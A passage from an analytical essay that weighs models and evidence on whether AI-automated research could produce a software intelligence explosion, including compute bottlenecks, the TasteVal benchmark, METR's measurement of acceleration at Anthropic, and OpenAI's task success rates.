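which economists call the returns to research. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With $\lambda\alpha$ at 0.3 and $\beta$ at 0.25, $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before. With $\beta$ at 0.6, $r$ is 0.5 and each takes 23% longer.

In the ranges Kwa used, labour's exponent is at most 0.35 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3. Labour in his model grows at most as the two-thirds power of software, so software's effective exponent through labour is at most about 0.23, which is below the lowest value of $\beta$. Therefore, none of his simulations could keep accelerating if compute stopped growing, and his forecast of a several-hundredfold increase in research output depends on more chips as well as better AI.

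Researchers estimate $r$ from the past, and the estimate depends on how much credit they give to compute. When software, labour and compute all grow at steady rates $g_S$, $g_L$ and $g_C$, the formula implies

$$r = \frac{\alpha\, g_S}{\alpha\, g_L + (1-\alpha)\, g_C}$$

As an illustration, suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months, the rate that Eth and Davidson settled on. Let research staff double every year and compute for experiments grow 2.6-fold, as in Kwa's model:

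| Labour's share in research, α | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.47 |

The same history implies that the loop runs away if labour's share is above about 58% and fades if it is below. Kwa's range for the share, 12% to 35%, gives an $r$ of about 0.2 to 0.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flaws of this kind in the data and models behind existing estimates, and therefore calls for experiments.

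The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, although ever less efficiently. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula without that assumption:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress. When $\rho$ is close to 0, this is the earlier formula with equal shares for labour and compute. When $\rho$ is negative, each input can hold back the other. With compute fixed at today's amount, more labour has these effects:

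| AI labour (today = 1) | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| No limit | no limit | 32 | 2 |

The last two columns are saturating curves. The first two columns differ by only 14% at ten times the labour, so a company whose AI had increased its labour that much could hardly tell whether it faced a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

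These ceilings are also multiples of the present pace, and they depend on the weights the formula gives to today's mix of people and chips. If the middle column applied to a company with today's chips and a single researcher, no number of added colleagues could raise output above 32 times what that one person achieves. That is hard to believe, so the weights must vary with the starting point. Using such a ceiling therefore requires evidence of how much one more researcher contributes now.

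### The case for a strong acceleration

Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. For language models, they cite an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They choose a value between these estimates, about six months, as the doubling time for efficiency in both training and running models. They conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which in their model means that feedback would more than offset diminishing returns.

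Their efficiency figure leaves out new abilities, which may have mattered more, so it could understate progress. It could also be too high. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to reach a GPT-2-level loss 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. At that rate, labour's share in the illustration above would have to exceed 80% for $r$ to reach 1.

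Davidson and Houlden start from the day a company deploys AI that fully automates its research. They define this as the ability to replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. They hold compute fixed and ask how far software would then improve. Three inputs drive the answer:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First jump in the speed of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
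| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | about 10 |

They estimated the first jump from surveys of AI researchers, a list of things such AI could do, and a simple version of their formula. They based $r$ on past growth, adjusting for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous.

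In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happened within one year. In about 20%, at least ten years did. These figures refer to total progress, about half of which has come from more compute, so achieving three years of it through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year, and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm.

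Most of this result comes from the first jump rather than the feedback that follows. A constant sixfold speedup of software progress would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a constant twentyfold speedup would be enough for ten. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, the first jump has a 60% chance of exceeding sixfold and a 17% chance of exceeding twentyfold, which almost exactly matches their simulation results for three and ten years of progress in one year. Feedback makes a clearer difference over short periods. Three years of progress in four months would need a constant 18-fold speedup. The distribution gives a 21% chance of a first jump that large, but their simulations gave about a 40% chance of progress that fast.

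The first jump is therefore the input that most needs evidence. If the exponent on labour is in Kwa's range of about 0.1 to 0.35, 900 times the labour makes software progress only 2 to 11 times as fast. A speed-up of 8 to 32 times, the upper half of Davidson and Houlden's range, would require an exponent of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

### Where the software ceiling enters

Without a limit, an $r$ above 1 would carry software to infinite efficiency at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by subtracting a fixed amount from $r$ every time software doubles, chosen so that $r$ reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration stops much earlier, when $r$ falls to 1. If $r$ starts at $r_0$, that happens after a fraction

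$$1 - \frac{1}{r_0}$$

of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings. With the median value of 1.2, progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way up. If $r_0$ is 2 it stops halfway, and if $r_0$ is 3.6 it stops 72% of the way.

With all three inputs near their medians, the pace hardly changes in the first year. A constant eightfold speedup would double software efficiency about 13 times in that year, and the full model, with $\lambda\alpha$ set to 0.3 for illustration, gives about 14 doublings. A distant ceiling matters mainly in simulations where $r$ starts well above 1.

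Davidson and Houlden estimated this ceiling using human learning as a reference, rather than fitting it to data. They estimated that AI trained with $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. They then guessed the size of possible further gains, such as those from better data and better learning algorithms. Matching human learning accounts for 4 of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that the other 2 to 12 are guesswork. They also describe their rule for reducing $r$ as very specific and possibly too aggressive or too conservative.

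The broad conclusion held in a version where developers spend some of the software gains on shorter training runs, and in another where AI speeds up research gradually before it automates all of it. No version includes a pause to check that the new systems are safe or to understand what has changed, so the weeks of testing in a real development cycle could slow progress more than these results suggest.

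### The case against a self-sustaining loop

Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He measures its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. If his scale is comparable with $r$, that is below the lowest value that Davidson and Houlden considered.

In his October sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the figure a "tentative calibration" and repeats the evidence behind his scepticism. OpenAI's AI token use per researcher had risen 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had risen only 1.6-fold. Training runs and longer thinking also bring steeply diminishing returns, so maintaining the current pace takes ever more resources.

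The OpenAI figures imply that experiments grew as roughly the 0.1 power of AI use. At that rate, doubling the number of experiments takes about a thousand times as many tokens. If the exponent for labour is 0.1 and $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1, then $r$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the same range as Naam's estimate.

However, the token and experiment counts are also the weakest inputs in the argument. Tokens are a poor measure of labour because a model can use thousands of them on a small task. The number of experiments doesn't show whether they were larger or better chosen. It also can't rise much if a company has few spare chips, however good its AI becomes, so a small rise may reflect a shortage of compute rather than weak AI. Such a shortage would still slow progress, but more chips could relieve it.

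Naam objects to the returns that Eth and Davidson assume from adding AI researchers. In their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, an exponent of 1. Another 2026 paper, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4. In the experiments Naam reviews, larger teams of AI agents gained much less on hard problems, and in the clearest cases each tenfold increase in the number of agents added about as much as the previous one, or less. Returns that weak can't sustain a loop if every doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research.

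About 10,000 agents worked at the same time on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, but Naam replies that this number doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed. This is a strong objection to the assumption that a million copies of one model amount to a million good researchers, but a weaker objection to a loop in which each new model is also a better researcher than the last.

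Cunningham and colleagues reached a milder version of his conclusion. They call acceleration self-sustaining if algorithms improve at a rising rate even when human labour and compute stay fixed. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

$$(1-\beta) + ab > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. In the second, $b$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and $a$ is the percentage by which algorithmic improvement speeds up when capability rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if $ab$ exceeds $\beta$. This generalizes the earlier condition. Cunningham and colleagues let these values change over time, so an acceleration can start and then fade as compute, data or human judgement runs short.

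The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. It puts the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. The loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is, rather than 5 to 10 times, and the authors think it has been getting stronger. METR (2026), a note by two of the authors, describes the calibration as very loose and the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

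*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November summary of the debate, adds an economic argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from very weak to superhuman within a few years because computers could check its answers.

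Patel estimates that an automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, and so do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. With Kwa's exponents, 50 times the labour makes software progress only 1.5 to 4 times as fast. Patel's argument therefore depends on AI choosing better experiments as well as running more of them.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

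*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline.

The model or person under test only described experiments and interpreted reports. The same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, to keep taste separate from coding ability. Each attempt had one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within 120 hours of real time. Twenty models from 2023 to 2026 attempted each task, usually six times.

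The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. In the 24-week example, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the eight weeks of experiments to 3.5, so the cycle with tenfold labour would take 14.1 weeks instead of 18.6.

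The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. It has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain in capability on the ECI (3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier, because results differ greatly between tasks.

The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accounting for the compute used. Models have rapidly become faster at matching an expert's results, which would shorten the research stage of a cycle. Their best results have improved much more slowly, so the evidence for larger gains per cycle is weaker.

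Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict an experiment's score before it runs. They fitted a logistic curve to the prediction error, with both limits fixed in advance. The upper limit is the error from assuming that the next score will equal the last. The lower limit is the error that random variation makes unavoidable, which they estimated by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Models have closed half the gap between these limits, and the fitted curve reaches 90% in October 2030. The estimated lower limit leaves out variation in how the coding agent carries out instructions, so the true limit may be closer to the models' current error.

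### What TasteVal changes

A compute multiplier loosens the limit that a fixed stock of chips puts on research. In the formula with a ceiling of 32, doubling the effective compute doubles the ceiling as well, even if nobody buys a chip. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, suppose that the multiplier grows as the power $m$ of software efficiency. The returns to research become

$$r = \frac{\lambda\left[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m\right]}{\beta}$$

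If labour's share is 50% and $m$ is 0.5, $r$ rises by half. In the earlier illustration, $r$ would rise from 0.83 to 1.25, so the loop would accelerate instead of fading. Davidson and Houlden already allow for AI becoming more intelligent, so adding the full effect to their estimate would count some of it twice.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models. In one of them, the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, taste originally doubled about every 8 ECI points. Changing this to their figure of 4.6 raised the chance that improvements in taste alone would make research accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They stress that this is a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work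 on, improve just as fast.

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the new rate adds about 0.15 per ECI point to the logarithm of effective compute for experiments. This gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. A self-sustaining loop depends on nearly complete automation. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, the loop becomes self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible. If people still receive a third of the spending, the loop becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

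TasteVal bears on Naam's argument because it is evidence that better models get more from the same chips, an effect that a count of experiments would miss. It doesn't resolve his doubts about conceptual breakthroughs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions by the same standard, so this weakness is not peculiar to AI, at least within 40 chip-hours.

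The tasks are also easier to check than most research at the leading companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Both multipliers fell by similar proportions, so the estimated growth rate may be right even if the multipliers themselves are too high. Each task ran on a single chip, one experiment at a time, and nobody has measured whether the trend is the same when thousands of chips run experiments at once.

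### What forecasters expected

In an August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The definition covers progress from any source and doesn't depend on how often companies release models.

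The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration was most likely to come from improvements made after a model's initial training and unlikely to come from physical compute. When asked to assume that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. This removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecast. Success on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have given them little new information, since many already expected models to saturate that benchmark by 2027.

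The experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 60%, which also assumes full automation, is similar. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical, even under that condition. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, whose answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR calls the medians only suggestive.

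## Checking the forecasts against measured acceleration

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters an outside estimate to compare with their models. METR spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 key employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

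The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. METR, which also considered evidence it could not publish, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3.

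METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. A limit could also exist but not yet be visible, as with the labour and compute formulas compared earlier.

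Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about the cause. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

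The estimate is very close to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is two years of progress in one year. In August the company reported a speedup of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has met its threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The index alone could not have shown whether the company had met the threshold, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two.

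### Other explanations for the steeper slope

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Rodriguez writes that almost every version of the analysis gave around two, so 1.1 is an outlier. But a steeper line can have several causes.

Model size could explain some of the measured acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez cites Ord's calculation that, allowing for such a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If scores rise by a steady 15 points a year but also jump by 6 points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to that year has a slope of 24 points, which looks like a 1.6-fold acceleration. Anthropic calculated that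 Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend.

A jump would have to be about nine points to produce the whole change in METR's slope by itself. The replotted data in dprkay's post fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, so some acceleration probably remains after the correction. On the cause of the jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance."

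Comparing models of the same size over time would test this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. If AI were accelerating all of Anthropic's research, later Opus models should rise further above that trend. If Anthropic published each model's training compute, others could also correct for size. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That describes METR's reasoning fairly, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

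Anthropic may also have started from an unusually low rate. METR acknowledges that growth in 2023–2025 may have been too slow to serve as a normal baseline, and a company catching up can copy methods its competitors have already tested. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a more specific version of this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's change could be the same reinforcement-learning gain arriving later.

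The dates of the first acceleration support this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If AI assistance now doubles the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, since its researchers use agents heavily too. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's internal figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two figures come from different versions of the index.

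On this explanation, Anthropic is on the steep early part of a new method's S-curve, and its progress will slow as the method approaches a ceiling. The company could test this by plotting scores against reinforcement learning compute, with one curve for each training recipe, as Khatri and colleagues did. If recent models all lie on one steep curve, most of the gain came from using more compute on a known method. If each recipe's curve is higher than the last, and the improvements are coming faster, researchers are finding better methods more quickly, perhaps with AI's help. Tadepalli looked for signs of catching up in public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but according to Rodriguez he was convinced by it.

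The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so scores could rise faster without faster progress on open-ended work. METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact instead. Rodriguez points out that mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, although AI is now solving Millennium Prize problems. Researchers could test whether quality has accelerated as well by giving each generation of models the same open-ended projects and having experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

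Revenue is also ambiguous evidence of acceleration, although it doesn't depend on an automatic test. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 essay, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year throughout, and combined growth accelerated mainly because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

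A randomised trial would give the most direct evidence on AI's contribution. A company could assign some teams the newest models and others last year's, then compare their research after several months. METR found it could no longer run such a trial with ordinary developers because they were too unwilling to work without AI. A company's management could still run one, but it would slow some of its own teams.

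### What automated share would explain the acceleration

To compare METR's result with a forecast, one can run Kwa's timelines model backwards. Anthropic's index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so the acceleration is 0.9 of the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. In Kwa's model, AI that does a share $f$ of the tasks multiplies labour by $1/(1-f)$, and software progress rises as the power $\alpha$ of labour. Treating progress on the index as software progress, and calling its speedup $s$, gives

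$$s = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 1 - s^{-1/\alpha}$$

The next table applies this formula with $s = 1.72$. Kwa's range for $\alpha$ is about 0.1 to 0.35. The first row uses 0.55, a value from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Labour exponent, α | Speedup of labour | Automated share | Share if AI speeds up only software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.7 | 63% | 75% |
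| 0.35 | 4.7 | 79% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 89% | 95% |
| 0.12 | 92 | 99% | 99.8% |

The last column drops the assumption that the index measures only software. Capability depends on effective compute, which also grows as companies buy more chips. At Kwa's growth rates (5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute), software progress must become 2.15 times as fast for effective compute to grow 1.72 times as fast.

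The same measurement fits very different positions on the automation curve. With slow automation ($1/v = 3$), going from a 79% share to 99% takes about 15,000 times as much effective compute, or 3.7 years at 13-fold growth a year. If $\alpha$ is 0.35, the measurement implies that most of that growth still lies ahead, but if $\alpha$ is 0.12, it implies that Anthropic has already reached 99%. The acceleration is also uncertain. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration corresponds to shares from 58% to 98%.

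These shares are higher than the model implied. In METR's note on the model, Kwa put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026. At his initial growth rate, effective compute grows nearly sevenfold in nine months, which raises the share to about 54% by October, starting from the middle of his ranges. Software progress would then be 1.3 times as fast as without AI if $\alpha$ is 0.35, and 1.2 times if it is 0.25. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

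With Kwa's highest starting share and fastest automation, the share reaches 78%, roughly the lowest value that his exponents permit in the table. If METR's 1.9 is right, automation has been at least as fast as the fast end of his forecast. If Ord's 1.4 is right and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI makes progress 1.32 times as fast, which the middle of Kwa's ranges predicts almost exactly when $\alpha$ is 0.35. Whether the forecast was accurate or much too slow therefore depends on who is right about one jump in test scores.

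Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in a similar way but gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, an exponent of 0.5. She estimates that software progress is 2 to 3 times as fast with AI, so labour must have sped up by the square of that, 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She therefore raises her estimate of the current labour speedup to about tenfold, though she calls it very uncertain. By tenfold she means that each researcher in effect has ten days for every calendar day, rather than the output of a team of ten, which would lose time to coordination.

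Her figure is close to what Anthropic's employees report. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express says that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's strongest internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. A twelvefold speedup of labour would imply a share of 92% and, given an overall speedup of 1.72, an exponent of 0.22. But such reports can be badly wrong. Experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%.

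### What code output implies

Code output is an alternative to self-reported productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI had not sped up the other half. If output is the geometric mean of the two kinds of work, eight times the code makes a researcher $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ times as productive.

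The result changes surprisingly little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Kwa's more general formula uses $\sigma$ for how easily one can replace the other:

| Substitution, σ | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times the output. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of their day coding, and a smaller speedup per hour gives the same output. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold increase because 8 is close to $e^2$ (about 7.4).

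The quality of the extra code matters more, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may use it to make things they would never have bothered to write themselves. In METR's trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). After correcting for that and for larger speedups on less important code, Kwa gets 1.8 to 2.1 times the research output per person. His preferred estimate is 2.5. AI probably also helps with work other than coding, which would raise the figure. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

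Kwa's result also shows how much the estimated speedup of research depends on the labour exponent. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 2.83-fold speedup of researchers makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast, close to the 1.72 inferred from METR's study. With the exponents from Kwa's own timelines model, the same speedup of researchers makes research only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. Either labour contributes more to research than that model assumed, or AI has sped up researchers more than the code figures suggest, or METR's estimate is too high. The measurements were also taken a few months apart, and Anthropic adopted stronger models in between.

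Anthropic's other figures don't correspond to the share in the formula either. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, but much of a researcher's job is not coding. Anthropic also estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

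If the automated share really were 26%, labour would be 1.35 times as fast, and Kwa's highest exponent would give progress 1.11 times as fast. But Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people rather than by working alone. A task that a person leads but finishes in a tenth of the time with AI's help doesn't count towards the 26%, yet it adds a good deal to the acceleration. Using the formula would require dividing each such task into the parts AI does and the parts people do, and no company has published such a breakdown.

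### OpenAI's results by task

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete tasks that researchers give them during ordinary work. In OpenAI's November results, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The average hides large differences between types of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
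|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication tasks overall | 69% |
| Analysis overall | 58% |
| Research infrastructure overall | 43% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The category totals come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Research speeds up less than the average suggests if the types of work AI is weak at hold back the others. Suppose two kinds of task each take half of a project's time, and AI now does 79% of one and 25% of the other. People still have to do 48% of the work, so under Amdahl's law the project goes 2.1 times as fast. If AI did all of the first kind, the project would go only 2.7 times as fast.

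OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. The success rates also cover only work that someone chose to delegate, so they are not an estimate of the automated share of all research.

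OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. If the staff answer is taken literally, a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as a full team without agents, so the agents make each person 1.67 times as productive. If both sacrifices would slow research equally, labour's share in research is 41%, and the agents make overall research 1.23 times as fast. That is well below METR's figure for Anthropic. The estimate is rough because employees may value colleagues for reasons other than output, but it is based on answers about real trade-offs rather than general impressions of speed.

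Most of the important ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people. Its researchers on post-training (the later stages of training) and safety said all the key ideas came from people, while some in pretraining said they had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent. Employees also rated AI as worse than themselves at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was not at all sure this advantage would last.

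METR's November tests of judgement, reported by Kinniment and colleagues, suggest the same weakness. If it persists, people will spend a growing share of their time on work that needs judgement as AI takes over the rest. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, itself cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the number of experiments or the amount of code.

### How far real tasks lag the charts

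In his November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to argue that standard forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He puts the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time at 16 minutes. That figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so the gap between the raw data and the charts is even larger. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

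METR explains part of the gap by noting that it timed its tasks with people new to a project, while an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but points out that his gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold, and that the OpenAI gap has widened since June.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check at the 50% level. Fitting METR's logistic formula to the two ranges of task length, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives:

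| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling every five months. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would have grown about 3.1-fold. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, because agents improved faster on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the success curve.

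The 80% figures come from extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the data, so they are much less certain than the 50% figures. But they agree with Naam's finding that reliable performance on real work has improved slowly. Unclear requests and broken tools could be one reason, because they cause failures even on short tasks, which makes an 80% success rate hard to reach however capable the model is. Naam's correction only partly removes their effect.

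His argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that treat an agent with a long time horizon as a worker who needs no supervision. It is weaker as evidence that AI isn't accelerating research, because an agent that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its work is quick to check. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so the time saved varies from task to task.

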